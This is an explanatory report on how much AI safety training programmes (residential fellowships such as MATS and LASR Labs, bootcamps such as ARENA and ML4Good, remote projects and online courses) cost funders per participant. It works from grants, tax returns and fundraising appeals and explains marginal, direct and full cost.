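# What AI safety training costs per participant: residential fellowships, bootcamps, remote projects and online courses

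## The four formats and what "cost per participant" means

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research and work on law and policy. Many people enter it through short training programmes run by small specialist organisations and funded by philanthropic donors, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). Participants seldom pay anything. Funders pay from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands per participant, but the published figures are hard to compare because people use "cost per participant" for several different quantities.

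Most of this training takes one of four forms. A residential fellowship is a full-time, in-person research programme of about two to three months where participants work under a mentor or supervisor. MATS, which has 631 alumni, runs one in Berkeley and London. Its winter 2027 fellows get twelve weeks of mentorship, plus housing, meals, travel, a computing allowance and a stipend for living expenses. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into teams of three or four, and each team writes a paper over thirteen weeks. Past members include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and chemists and physicists with doctorates but no previous work on AI safety. The programme's funders pay for nearly everything, including participants' rent.

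Bootcamps are full-time taught courses that last one to six weeks and usually meet in person. They teach skills but don't include supervised research. ARENA planned its ninth run as a four-week course, with an optional revision week beforehand, for about 30 people in London in October and November 2026. It looks for applicants who code well in Python and know some of the mathematics behind machine learning. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, visas, accommodation and meals.

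In a remote project programme, small teams or individual mentees work online and part-time on a research project for about three months, mostly unpaid. SPAR takes undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. AI Safety Camp forms teams around projects it has already selected. Participants support themselves, so donors' money goes mainly to organisers and research expenses.

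A facilitated online course is lighter still, with free readings and small-group video discussions with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes six days at five hours a day, or six weeks at five hours a week, with about eight people in each group. Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* explains that BlueDot admits participants by application and pays its facilitators. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* describes the organisation as a philanthropic startup that has raised $71 million and trained more than 10,000 people since 2022.

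### Marginal, direct and full cost

Suppose a hypothetical programme has fixed costs of $200,000 and spends another $10,000 per participant on housing, food and a stipend. With 20 participants it spends $400,000, or $20,000 each. With 40 it spends $600,000, or $15,000 each, so each of the 20 additional participants costs $10,000. An organiser who wants to expand from 20 participants can correctly quote $10,000 per participant, and a critic who divides last year's spending by the number of participants can correctly quote $20,000.

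The $10,000 is the marginal cost, the amount one more participant adds to the programme's spending. It is the right figure for a funder deciding whether to pay for a larger cohort in an existing programme, but it holds only within limits. The American Institutes for Research's *Standards for the Economic Evaluation of Educational and Social Programs* (2021) separates fixed and variable costs from "lumpy" ones, which rise in steps, as when a school needs another teacher and classroom for every 26th pupil. If the invented programme rents a house with 40 beds, and a second house costs $60,000, then the 41st participant adds $70,000 and the 42nd adds $10,000 again. A marginal cost is therefore of little use unless the organiser also says how many more people the programme can take at that cost.

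Direct cost is spending on one run of a programme, excluding the organisation's year-round staff and overheads. Suppose $80,000 of the fixed $200,000 pays for teachers and rooms hired for this run alone, and the other $120,000 pays for permanent salaries and an office. With 40 participants, the direct cost is then $12,000 per participant. A budget for a single cohort may include only direct costs, which makes the programme look cheaper than a rival whose budget includes the director's salary.

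Full cost is all spending needed to run the programme, including permanent staff, overheads and money paid through other organisations, divided by the number of participants. For the invented programme it is $15,000 with 40 participants and $20,000 with 20. If a second charity paid the stipends, the programme's own accounts would show a smaller total, but the full cost would be the same. Full cost is the fairest basis for comparing formats, since a fellowship and an online course may need very different amounts of permanent staff time. It still depends on the number of participants, so a first-year programme with half its places empty can look expensive for reasons unrelated to its format.

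### Working out a figure

The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose the period. One cohort is the natural unit if the accounts allow it, and otherwise a whole financial year with every cohort that fell in it. The American Institutes for Research recommends spreading start-up spending over the life of the programme, and leaving it out when the question is what an existing programme costs to continue.
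2. Add up the spending from every payer, counting each dollar once. If one charity passes part of its grant to another, the same money turns up in two sets of records.
3. Count participants, and say whether they are the people the programme accepted, those who started or those who finished. If the invented programme accepts 44, starts with 40 and finishes with 32, its $600,000 comes to about $13,600, $15,000 or $18,750 a head.
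4. Convert foreign currency at the rate on the date of the grant, and state the rate. The £15,000 that LASR Labs gives each participant for living expenses is $18,750 at $1.25 to the pound and $20,250 at $1.35.
5. Where programmes differ in length, divide by hours of training.

Step two causes the most trouble because many organisations run several programmes with the same staff. The American Institutes for Research lists various ways to divide a shared cost and concedes that some are arbitrary. The choice of method can affect the result more than anything else. Suppose an organisation has $300,000 of overheads, a fellowship for 30 people and an online course for 970. If it divides the overheads by headcount, each fellow's share is $300. If it splits them equally between the two programmes, each fellow's share is $5,000. If it divides them in proportion to direct spending, and the fellowship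 accounts for nine-tenths of that spending, each fellow's share is $9,000. Headcount is a poor rule here because a fellow who lives in for three months takes far more staff time than someone who joins a weekly call. If nobody has logged staff hours, dividing overheads by direct spending is a better guess.

The guide recommends choosing whom to count based on the question being asked and the outcome the cost will be compared with. For in-person programmes, the number of people who started is a sensible default, because the programme has already paid for their beds and flights. For a free online course, where participants lose no money by leaving, the number who finished matters too.

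Length varies even within a single programme. MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks, and the winter one runs for twelve. At 40 hours a week, a cost of $15,000 works out at $37.50 an hour over ten weeks and $31.25 over twelve. Length varies much more between formats. The rough totals below assume a 40-hour week for full-time programmes and thirteen weeks for a three-month one.

| Format | Example | Length | Hours per participant |
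|---|---|---|---|
| Residential fellowship | MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, full-time | about 480 |
| Bootcamp | ARENA, autumn 2026 | 4–5 weeks, full-time | 160–200 |
| Remote project programme | SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months at 5–20 hours a week | 65–260 |
| Facilitated online course | BlueDot Impact, technical course | 6 days or 6 weeks | about 30 |

A fellowship could therefore cost sixteen times as much as an online course but the same per hour. Dividing cost by hours corrects only for length, so an hour of assigned reading counts as much as an hour one-on-one with an experienced researcher.

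### What each kind of record shows

Few programmes publish complete accounts, so most estimates start from grants, fundraising pages and tax filings.

A grant record shows how much one funder has promised to one recipient, sometimes over several years. If a fellowship runs two cohorts of 40 people each year, a three-year grant of $1.2 million comes to $5,000 for each of 240 participants. Mistaking the grant for one cohort's budget would give $30,000 per participant. The funder may later raise or cut the sum, and other funders may cover part of the full cost. General support grants are even harder to use because they fund the whole organisation and may pay for research, events or office space as well as training.

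A fundraising page describes planned spending, which can change with the amount raised. For its twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp asked donors for up to $126,000 to cover organisers' salaries and project support. Further donations, up to a total of $180,000, would let the camp plan further ahead and, at the top of the range, look for an additional organiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching contributions dollar for dollar, with up to $90,000 of matching money left. Dividing $126,000 by the number of participants would therefore give the cost per participant of the smaller version of the plan, and might leave out the matching money. In its funding case for the eleventh edition, the camp made stipends depend on extra money and offered them only to participants who said a stipend would help their work.

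Tax filings come closest to showing what an organisation spent. US charities file an annual return, Form 990, which gives totals for salaries, grants and other expenses, but only for the organisation that files it. According to an early version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS could not provide funding, and a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, had offered participants a stipend of $14,400. MATS paid for travel, housing, office space and weekday meals. A filing for MATS alone would have left out the stipends, which on those terms were a large share of the cost per participant. A tax year may also split a cohort, and filings combine spending on all of an organisation's activities.

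Calls for applications are useful for finding a programme's length, its number of places and what it pays for, but many of the sums in them are maximums. Winter 2027 fellows on the technical tracks at MATS may use up to $16,000 of computing a month, and projects at SPAR can apply for up to $30,000 in research expenses. Multiplying either sum by the number of places or projects gives the most the programme could spend on that item, which may be far more than it does spend.

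None of these records is enough alone. A reasonable estimate combines total spending from a filing or final accounts, the number of participants from the programme, and any money in other organisations' grants that the filing would miss. An estimate based only on a plan or a single grant should be labelled as such.

### Costs that no funder's record shows

Education economists have a standard method for costing a programme, called the ingredients method, which goes back to work by Henry Levin in the 1970s. The analyst lists the quantity and quality of every resource the programme uses, prices each one, multiplies price by quantity and adds up the results. The price is the opportunity cost, meaning the resource's value in its best alternative use, so even a donated classroom or a volunteer's afternoon has a price. Belfield, Bowden and Levin (2018) argue in *Cost estimation in education* that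 budgets are unlikely to be adequate for this analysis. A budget shows how money flows, but programmes also use resources they don't pay for.

Cost per participant depends on whose costs are counted. *Cost Analysis* (2020), a starter kit from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, illustrates this with a hypothetical reading programme. The school pays $325 per pupil for teachers' training time, fees, a classroom and workbooks. Volunteers also give time worth $170 per pupil at the minimum wage, which brings the cost to society to $495 per pupil.

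By this standard even the full cost is too low for many AI safety programmes, because it includes only spending. The clearest omission is mentors' unpaid time. SPAR mentors give two to ten hours a week for three months, or roughly 26 to 130 hours, and according to an earlier version of its site, neither mentors nor mentees received funding from SPAR. Standard practice is to value volunteers' time at the market rate for their work. At an assumed $100 an hour, a mentor's time would be worth $2,600 to $13,000, or about $870 to $4,300 per mentee in a team of three. In a programme that pays no stipends and provides no housing, that could rival the funder's entire spending on each participant. AI Safety Camp also relies on donated time, since it requires project leads to put in at least ten hours a week.

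Organisers also subsidise a programme, less visibly, when they work for less than they could earn elsewhere. If the director of the invented programme takes $50,000 for a job that would pay $100,000 elsewhere, the accounts understate the cost by $1,250 for each of 40 participants. This matters most to a funder who hopes to copy the programme in another city or keep it going after the founder leaves, because a new director may want the market salary.

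Participants give up earnings too. The Institute of Education Sciences says that analysts should value the time of adult learners, who could have spent it working for wages, and J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, lists participants' time among the costs to users. A student who joins a weekly evening call may lose almost nothing, but an engineer who leaves a job for a fellowship can lose more in wages than the stipend pays. If she earned $2,500 a week, twelve weeks away would cost her $30,000, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* put the stipend for that period at $19,200. Adding the two would be double-counting, because the stipend shifts part of her loss onto the funder. The cost of her time is $30,000, of which the funder bears $19,200 and she bears $10,800. If the programme were unpaid, the cost of her time would be the same, but she would bear all of it.

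For a funder with a fixed sum to give away, spending is still the figure to start from. The American Institutes for Research accepts a single payer's point of view when the analysis is for that payer, and asks only that the analyst describe what everyone else contributed. That description is useful because mentoring is harder to expand with money than housing is. A program can rent another house in a few weeks, but mentors are researchers already in the field, and the hours they give to trainees come out of their own research or their evenings.

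## Residential fellowships in Berkeley and London

MATS is the best-documented residential fellowship. It has given donors several estimates of the cost of one more fellow, ranging from $22,400 to $40,800. Its full cost per fellow is higher, probably $39,000 to $47,000 in summer 2024 and perhaps $60,000 in 2025–26. Fellowships in London seem to cost their main funder less, though part of the difference comes from what the programmes provide rather than where they are.

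### The cost of one more fellow at MATS

MATS gave its early cost figures on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave another figure when he asked for donations towards the summer 2025 cohort. He gave the latest, for the 2026 cohorts, in November 2025.

| Cohort | Stated cost of one more fellow | What MATS said about it |
|---|---|---|
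| Winter 2023–24 | $22,400 | Worked out after the cohort |
| Summer 2024 | $24,400 | Forecast |
| Undated | about $35,000 | Excludes staff time |
| Summer 2025 | $35,000 | Forecast |
| 2026 | $40,800 | Forecast |

Only the $22,400 figure reflects money already spent. MATS calculated it after donors on Manifund had paid about $190,000 for 8.5 extra fellows.

The undated $35,000 figure may be older than its place in the table suggests. The appeal it comes from describes the latest cohort as 60 fellows, and the winter 2023–24 cohort had 63, so MATS may have written that passage before that winter. The figure also covers "the entirety of the program", which could include the months-long extension that many fellows go on to. The steady rise from $22,400 to $40,800 may therefore come partly from comparing figures that cover different things.

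MATS did not itemise any of these figures. The Manifund appeal lists stipends, housing, offices, food, computing, events, travel, contractors and payroll, but only as things that gifts to the organisation may pay for. A higher stipend can't explain the rise from $24,400 to $35,000, because fellows were due $12,000 in summer 2024 and MATS advertised the same sum for winter 2024–25 and summer 2025. Lengthening the programme from ten weeks to twelve could by itself account for the 17% rise from $35,000 to $40,800. Some later cohorts do run for twelve weeks, but Kidd gave no programme length with his figure.

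The figure of $22,400 per fellow does not fit well with another claim about the same winter. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour made room for about 18 more fellows. The cut saved $4,000 per fellow over ten 40-hour weeks. If a single budget had paid for everything at $22,400 per fellow, that saving would have raised the number of fellows it could fund from about 53 to 63, a gain of ten. If only the stipend budget had limited the number of fellows, the gain would have been 16, which is closer to 18. Stipends did come out of a separate budget, so that budget may have been the limit. If it was, dividing a donation by $22,400 was a poor way to predict how many fellows it would add.

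These prices also apply only while a cohort has unfunded places. During 2024 MATS announced that its summer cohort needed no more money, and it was not short of funds for winter 2024–25 either, so later gifts went towards later cohorts. For the 80 places MATS expected to have that winter, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows. But when Rocket and colleagues surveyed the previous winter's mentors, 95% said that time spent on an additional fellow would have come at the expense of their own projects, a loss that none of the dollar figures include.

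### The 2024 tax return

Before 2024, another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), was MATS's fiscal sponsor, which means it received donations and paid bills on MATS's behalf. MATS filed its first full tax return of its own for 2024. According to the copy on Siviq, a website that profiles US nonprofits from their tax returns, MATS received $6,308,393 that year and spent $2,926,442.

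MATS's own records support the income figure on the return. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists 2024 cash gifts that add up to $6,248,394, which is $59,999 less than the total on the return. The return also shows $60,000 still owed to MATS at the end of the year, which accounts for the difference to within a dollar. *Financial Transparency* does not list a return for 2025, so 2024 is the year to work from.

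The summer 2024 cohort had about 90 fellows, according to MATS's profile of one of them, *Guang-Yuan Hao*. Dividing the year's spending by 90 gives about $32,500 per fellow.

| Item | Spending in 2024 | Divided by 90 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $1,284,514 | $14,300 |
| "Program specific expenses" | $1,001,411 | $11,100 |
| Contractors, lawyers and accountants | $282,381 | $3,100 |
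| Travel | $129,988 | $1,400 |
| Occupancy | $116,474 | $1,300 |
| Everything else | $111,674 | $1,200 |
| Total | $2,926,442 | $32,500 |

MATS did not break down its "program specific expenses", but they probably include the fellows' housing. The occupancy line of $116,474 is too small to cover housing, since it comes to about $130 a week for each of 90 people over ten weeks. MATS also put three-quarters of that sum under management, where office rent would go.

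The $32,500 leaves out stipends, which AI Safety Support was still paying in summer 2024, at $12,000 a fellow according to MATS. The return is consistent with that, since it shows no grants to individuals. The stipend money came from the same funder, Coefficient Giving, which was then called Open Philanthropy. Its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* describes two grants made to AI Safety Support in May 2024, which totalled $2,381,609 and covered the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts. With about 90 fellows in the first cohort and 80 expected in the second, that is about $14,000 each. The $2,000 above the stipend may have paid for administration, or for participants in mentor Neel Nanda's four-week training phase, who could receive $4,800 without reaching the main programme.

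The same split existed a year earlier. For winter 2023–24, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $732,631, or about $11,600 for each of the 63 fellows, which was close to the stipend at the time.

It is harder to tell how many fellows the return covers. Three groups were active during 2024: the 63 fellows of the winter cohort, 36 people in an extension from April to July, and the 90 summer fellows. Counting the winter and summer cohorts together would lower the $32,500 to $19,100. That would be too low, because BERI must have paid many of the winter cohort's bills. BERI passed money to MATS in stages, and only $500,000 had arrived before May, when the winter cohort was already over. MATS had started the year with no assets and recorded no other income in those months, so it can't have spent much more than $500,000 on that cohort from its own account.

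Each summer fellow therefore cost roughly $39,000 to $46,500. The lower figure applies if the whole $500,000 was spent on the winter cohort, which leaves $2.43 million, or $27,000 per summer fellow, plus a $12,000 stipend. The higher figure applies if none of it was and each fellow accounts for $14,000 of AI Safety Support's money. Both figures include some spending on the extension and on preparing for the next winter, so the true cost of ten weeks in summer 2024 may be a little lower.

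The cost per fellow could be much lower still. In its return, MATS divided its programme spending between the fellowship, at $1,191,653, and "general programs and events held for alumni", at $1,024,181. If the second activity had nothing to do with training fellows, the fellowship and its share of management cost only $17,500 per summer fellow, or $29,500 with the stipend. That seems unlikely, because a third of the budget is a lot for a young organisation to spend on alumni events. The second figure may include the extension, since its participants had already finished the main programme, or staff time that served several activities.

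The return also suggests that the marginal cost of $24,400 quoted for summer 2024 included the stipend but not staff and overheads, which came to another $20,200 per fellow. Programme-specific expenses and programme travel together come to $12,300 per summer fellow, and adding a $12,000 stipend gives $24,300, within $100 of the quote. The match may be partly luck, since 90 is a rounded number of fellows and part of the spending belonged to other groups. Multiplying $24,400 by 90 gives $2.2 million, a little over half of the $4.0 million total for MATS's spending and the stipends.

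The cost of the winter 2023–24 cohort is harder to estimate because BERI handled most of the money. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $2,641,368 for MATS, on top of the stipend grant. Together the grants come to $53,600 for each of 63 fellows. But MATS told donors on Manifund that Open Philanthropy had funded twelve months of its running costs separately from any cohort, and the BERI grants may have included that money. BERI also passed $1.5 million on to MATS during 2024. If all of it came from these grants and paid for later activities, the winter cohort cost $29,700 per fellow, which leaves too wide a range to be much use.

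### The 2025 grant

In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded MATS $23.6 million over two years. MATS's donation list shows that it received half, $11,823,980, in July 2025. That November, Kidd said MATS supported 100 fellows twice a year, or 200 a year, so a year's instalment comes to about $59,000 per fellow.

There are good reasons to think this is too high, and the biggest is probably the extension. Fellows can apply to stay on for six to twelve months, and MATS's *Summer 2025* puts the acceptance rate at roughly 80%. MATS now arranges the money for extension fellows' stipends, housing and computing, but in 2024 many had to raise their own. Of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort, 42 applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, for money to continue, and 30 received it.

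An extension can cost more than the fellowship. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* records a $709,567 grant in October 2024 for up to ten mentors and fellows to continue their research, which is at least $71,000 a person. If 50 of the 200 fellows a year stayed on at that price, extensions would take $3.5 million of the annual $11.8 million, leaving $41,400 for each fellow in the main programme.

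A larger share of fellows may stay on for an extension. MATS reports that 36 people took part in the extension after winter 2023–24, equal to 57% of that cohort's size. If 57% of fellows stayed on at $71,000 each, $18,600 per fellow would remain for the main programme, less than half the $40,800 that Kidd quoted for one more fellow. So either most extensions cost well under $71,000 or other grants pay for some of them.

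The $59,000 figure is also too high if the grant was meant to pay for MATS's growth. In his November appeal, Kidd planned to expand the winter and summer cohorts to 120 fellows each and add an autumn cohort. This has largely happened. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*, an entry in an online reference on the field, lists 120 fellows for that summer, and MATS now runs three fellowships a year. If the grant paid for 200 fellows in its first year and 360 in its second, it would come to $42,200 per fellow. The grant is unlikely to have covered the whole expansion, because that amount is barely above Kidd's marginal cost and leaves almost nothing for staff, and because Kidd was still asking for money to expand four months after the first instalment.

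Some of the money may also go unspent for a while. In 2024 MATS spent 46% of what it received and ended the year with $3.4 million in net assets. Donors had restricted $2.9 million of that to particular uses, presumably including the winter cohort that started a week later. Dividing the 2024 income by 90 fellows gives $70,100 each, more than twice what MATS spent per fellow that year.

The estimate of $59,000 per fellow could also be too low, because the July instalment was not MATS's only income. Its cash donations for 2025 total $20.9 million, or $104,000 for each of 200 fellows. Only about $880,000 of this, or $4,400 per fellow, came from donors other than Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's advice. Those two gave $8.2 million in May and September on top of the July instalment. MATS does not state what that money was for. Some of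 it may have gone on research expenses, which Open Philanthropy funded separately for winter 2024–25. If the rest also paid for running the fellowship after July, $59,000 is too low. It is too low by another $12,000 for any cohort whose stipends still came from AI Safety Support, as they did in summer 2025.

A rough calculation starting from the $40,800 gives a similar answer. If that figure leaves out staff and overheads, as the $24,400 seems to have done, and those costs have grown in line with the number of fellows, adding the $20,200 from 2024 gives $61,000. Neither assumption is safe, since Kidd may have included some staff time in his figure, and a bigger programme should have lower fixed costs per fellow. About $60,000 is still the best single guess for 2025–26, but anything from $45,000 to $75,000 would be consistent with the records. The 2025 tax return should narrow that range if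 the stipends are added back and the extension is excluded.

### LASR Labs, ERA and Pivotal

London fellowships are smaller, and it is harder to tell how many fellows each grant covered. LASR Labs received £230,010 (about $289,000 at the time) from Open Philanthropy in 2024. According to its site, the summer 2024 cohort produced five papers. At one paper per team of three or four, the cohort probably had 15 to 20 participants. That would put the grant at £11,500 to £15,300 ($14,400 to $19,200) per participant.

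Most of the grant went to the participants. *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs* (Robertson, 2024) advertised £11,000 in pay for the thirteen weeks. At that rate, fifteen stipends cost £165,000 and twenty cost £220,000, which left between £10,000 and £65,000 for everything else, including food, travel, the office and the organisers. The grant can't have covered two cohorts of this size, because the stipends alone would have cost at least £330,000. LASR Labs has since raised the payment to £15,000, which adds £4,000 per participant to the cost of any later round.

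The rest of the money probably came through Arcadia Impact, LASR's parent organisation. Open Philanthropy gave Arcadia £1,256,600 (about $1.64 million) for an office called LEAH, effective altruism groups in London, LASR Labs and a project called Safe AI London. Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact — EA and AI Group Support in London* dates the grant to October 2024 but does not state how Arcadia was to divide the money or how long it was meant to last. Each tenth of the grant spent on a single cohort would add between £6,300 and £8,400 per participant. The figure of £11,500 to £15,300 per participant is therefore a minimum for LASR in 2024, and a reliable figure for the full cost would require Arcadia's internal accounts.

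ERA, in Cambridge, has had a much larger grant. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* gives it as £1,876,458, or $2,344,072, for two fellowship programmes and a conference on the technical side of AI governance. The grant description gives neither the number of fellows nor the cost of the conference, so the cost per fellow can only be estimated by assuming a number of fellows. With 40 fellows across both programmes, the grant would come to $58,600 each, about the same as the estimate for MATS in 2025–26. With 60 it would be $39,100, and with 80 it would be $29,300. The cost of the conference affects these figures less than the number of fellows does. If the conference cost £100,000, excluding it would lower the figure for 60 fellows by about $2,100.

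LASR Labs names the Pivotal Research Fellowship, also in London, among the programmes most like its own. Programmes with similar content can still differ in cost because of items such as LASR's stipends and MATS's housing. Calculating Pivotal's cost per participant would require its spending, its number of fellows and a list of its other funders, and guessing any of these would make the result worthless. Anyone considering a grant to ERA or Pivotal can ask for the last cohort's final accounts and the number of people who started.

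### Whether London is cheaper than Berkeley

The MATS and LASR figures below cover different things, so the last column matters as much as the amounts.

| Programme | Money counted | Per fellow | Per week | Main gap in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2024 | A year's spending plus stipends | $39,000–46,500 | $3,900–4,650 | Some spending belongs to other groups |
| LASR Labs, 2024 | One programme grant | $14,400–19,200 | $1,100–1,500 | Arcadia Impact's contribution |

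LASR was probably cheaper per week than MATS in 2024, but it is impossible to work out by how much from the grants. LASR appears to have cost about a third as much, though much of that gap could come from the missing money. To match MATS's weekly cost, one LASR cohort of 15 to 20 people would have had to use between 29% and 56% of the Arcadia grant. That seems unlikely because the grant also had to pay for an office, student groups and Safe AI London, though other donors may have helped too.

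LASR's lower cost per participant doesn't mean that London is cheaper than Berkeley. MATS gave its Berkeley fellows housing and a $12,000 stipend, while LASR gave its participants £11,000 (about $13,800) for living expenses and did not provide housing. MATS could have stayed in Berkeley and saved much of the $12,300 per fellow that it spent on programme expenses and travel by having fellows pay for housing out of their stipends. LASR's participants also work in teams under a shared supervisor, which may require less staff support than MATS's 90 fellows and 40 mentors.

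MATS now runs its fellowship in both Berkeley and London on the same terms, so comparing its spending per participant in the two cities would be a fair test of how location affects cost. Any saving in London would have to come from rent, food, flights and local salaries, and could be small, since neither city is cheap.

MATS has published little so far that shows how its costs in the two cities compare. Its 2024 return lists $133,191 of spending in Europe, with one office and two employees, at a time when part of the extension was in London. Divided among all 36 people in the extension, that is about $3,700 each for four months, far too little to live on. Other funders, chiefly the Long-Term Future Fund, were paying their living costs. MATS has since set up a British company, MATS Research UK Ltd, which will have to file its own accounts. Those accounts may not show spending in enough detail,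 so a funder choosing between the cities would do better to ask MATS for the cost of one more fellow at each site, with staff time and stipends stated separately.

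## Bootcamps

Bootcamps cost funders less per participant than the fellowships in Berkeley and London, mainly because they are shorter and most pay no stipend. ARENA's runs in London have cost its main funder £7,450 to £10,070 per participant ($9,640 to $12,350). ML4Good, which runs eight-day bootcamps in several countries, spends about €1,500 per participant directly, or perhaps $2,400 counting its permanent staff. Two students in Finland ran a six-week, mostly online bootcamp for about €775 per participant plus some help with travel, but they did much of the work for little or no pay.

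### ARENA's grants

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) received £245,895 from Open Philanthropy in July 2024. Its next run, ARENA 4.0, had 33 participants, so the grant comes to about £7,450 each if it funded that run. Open Philanthropy did not name the run it was funding, but the timing fits, and ARENA did not dispute the connection when a reader asked about it.

The next grant was more than three times as large. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists it as £845,790, awarded in January 2025 and revised that May. The grant description doesn't name any runs either, but ARENA's review of ARENA 7.0 calls that run arguably the best of its "2025 grant period" and compares it with ARENA 5.0 and 6.0. If the grant covered those three runs, which had 28, 27 and 29 participants, it comes to about £10,070 per participant.

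That figure depends heavily on how many runs the grant covered. Leaving out ARENA 7.0 because it took place in January and February 2026 would give £15,380 for each of the other 55 participants. Including a fourth run of 30 people would give £7,420, almost the same as in 2024. ARENA's wording suggests three runs, so £10,070 is the figure to use unless ARENA's accounts show otherwise.

The rise of £2,620 per participant has two causes of about equal size. The first is that ARENA 4.0 had more participants than any of the later three runs. With only 28 participants, its £245,895 budget would have come to £8,780 each, which is £1,330 more than it did. The other £1,290 comes from a bigger budget per run, about £282,000 instead of £246,000. Some of the extra money probably went on year-round staff, since ARENA now had three runs to organise, and some on housing. ARENA 7.0 put everyone in one block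 of serviced flats near the office, which cost slightly more than the scattered Airbnbs used before.

ARENA may also have had other funding. In its review of 7.0 it thanked only Coefficient Giving, so there is no sign of a second large donor for that run. The money for an earlier run was split between two organisations. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture* lists a grant of $223,569 to Conjecture, an AI company that was to host the programme, and mentions a second grant for the same programme to AI Safety Support. Dividing only the first grant by the number of participants would therefore understate the cost per participant. ARENA's grants could still understate the full cost today, though by less, because it teaches at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office whose other donors may subsidise the space.

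The figures are just as likely to err in the other direction, because ARENA also writes teaching material that other programmes use for free. After ARENA 7.0, it finished its largest expansion of that material so far, built a new website for it and hoped to hire a full-time content developer. ML4Good adapted part of its course from ARENA's, and the Finnish organisers taught from ARENA's material and borrowed its computing set-up. Whatever ARENA spends on this work makes its cost per London participant look higher than it is and the other two bootcamps look cheaper than they are.

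### ARENA's argument about stipends

ARENA argues that its marginal cost is low compared with other AI safety programmes because it pays only for travel and accommodation for four to five weeks, and no stipend, but it gives no figure. The claim is plausible. MATS's estimates of the cost of one more fellow range from $22,400 to $40,800, and even ARENA's average cost is only £10,070 (about $12,350), although an average can't directly test a claim about marginal cost.

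Most of this difference comes from the length and the stipend, which ARENA mentions, rather than from a cheaper way of running a programme. Six of the 29 participants in ARENA 7.0 skipped the optional first week, so the average stay was 4.8 weeks, and the 2025 grant comes to about $2,600 per participant per week. MATS's summer 2024 cohort cost $2,700 to $3,250 per fellow per week, excluding stipends. Without stipends, the two programmes cost similar amounts per week, even though ARENA teaches a set course and MATS supports individual research.

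Leaving out a stipend also changes who can come. ARENA 7.0 had seven participants with at least a year's experience as software engineers, who would each have had to take leave, quit or go without pay for a month or more. Of the 34 people ARENA first selected for that run, nine couldn't attend for various personal reasons. ARENA filled four of their places with people it had accepted in earlier rounds. This lowered the cost per participant, since a third of the grant was £9,720 each for 29 people and would have been £11,280 each for 25.

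### ML4Good's direct cost

ML4Good's figures come from Gergő Gaspar's interview with Carolina Oliveira, then one of the organisation's two full-time employees. She gave an average budget of about €30,000 per bootcamp. A typical eight-day bootcamp has about 20 participants, so the cost is about €1,500 each, or roughly $1,725 at $1.15 to the euro.

| ML4Good bootcamp | Budget | Participants | Per participant |
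|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest mentioned | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| Average | €30,000 | about 20 | €1,500 |
| Most expensive mentioned | €40,000 | 26 | €1,540 |

ML4Good planned the most expensive bootcamp for 30 people, but only 26 came. With all 30 places filled, it would have cost €1,330 per participant, which is below the average. The four empty places raised the cost per participant by about €200, or 15%.

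Staff are the biggest expense. Every bootcamp has at least one teacher, two to four teaching assistants, and a cook, since ML4Good serves vegan meals. Two experienced assistants can handle 20 participants, but Oliveira thought two new ones would struggle, so experienced assistants save money. ML4Good sometimes pays for a second teacher out of the current bootcamp's budget so that the newer one can lead a later bootcamp.

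Venue costs come second and vary more by country. Oliveira said renting space in the UK is very expensive and costs in Brazil and Colombia are much lower. She also expected a planned bootcamp in Canada to cost more than usual. She didn't say where the €22,000 bootcamp took place, so its low price could be due to a cheap country, a small teaching team or both.

Travel adds less to ML4Good's costs because it recruits by region and caps travel support at €180 a person. If twenty people claimed the maximum, travel support would cost €3,600, or 12% of an average budget. ARENA can't save in this way because its participants come to London from as far away as Argentina, Canada and the United States.

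Larger bootcamps don't seem to cost much less per participant. A bootcamp for 30 needs a bigger house and more assistants, and the one that ML4Good planned at that size cost €10,000 more than average. That is €1,000 for each of the ten extra places, but €1,670 for each of the six extra people who came, which is more than the average cost per participant. This is only weak evidence, because it compares one bootcamp with an average of others in different places.

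### From direct cost to full cost

The €30,000 is a direct cost, or close to one. Oliveira described the spending on a single bootcamp, and said that teachers and assistants were contractors and that only she and one colleague were full-time staff. The two of them handled applications, logistics and communication for all 12 bootcamps that year, and usually had 130 to 150 applications to read and about 40 people to interview for each. Their salaries probably came from a separate budget, in which case the full cost per participant is higher than €1,500.

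The June 2025 grant to ML4Good gives an idea of how much higher. Good Ventures lists it as £709,496 ($954,911) over two years. At 12 bootcamps and 240 participants a year, that comes to about $1,990 per participant.

| One year at ML4Good, with 12 bootcamps | Total | Per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the June 2025 grant | $477,500 | $1,990 |
| Direct cost at €30,000 a bootcamp | $414,000 | $1,725 |
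| Left for permanent staff and overheads | $63,500 | $265 |

The amount in the last row looks too small. It comes to $32,000 for each of two full-time employees, and it would also have to cover payroll taxes, insurance, accounting and software. So ML4Good probably had other funding, or planned to run fewer than 12 bootcamps a year or spend less than €30,000 on each.

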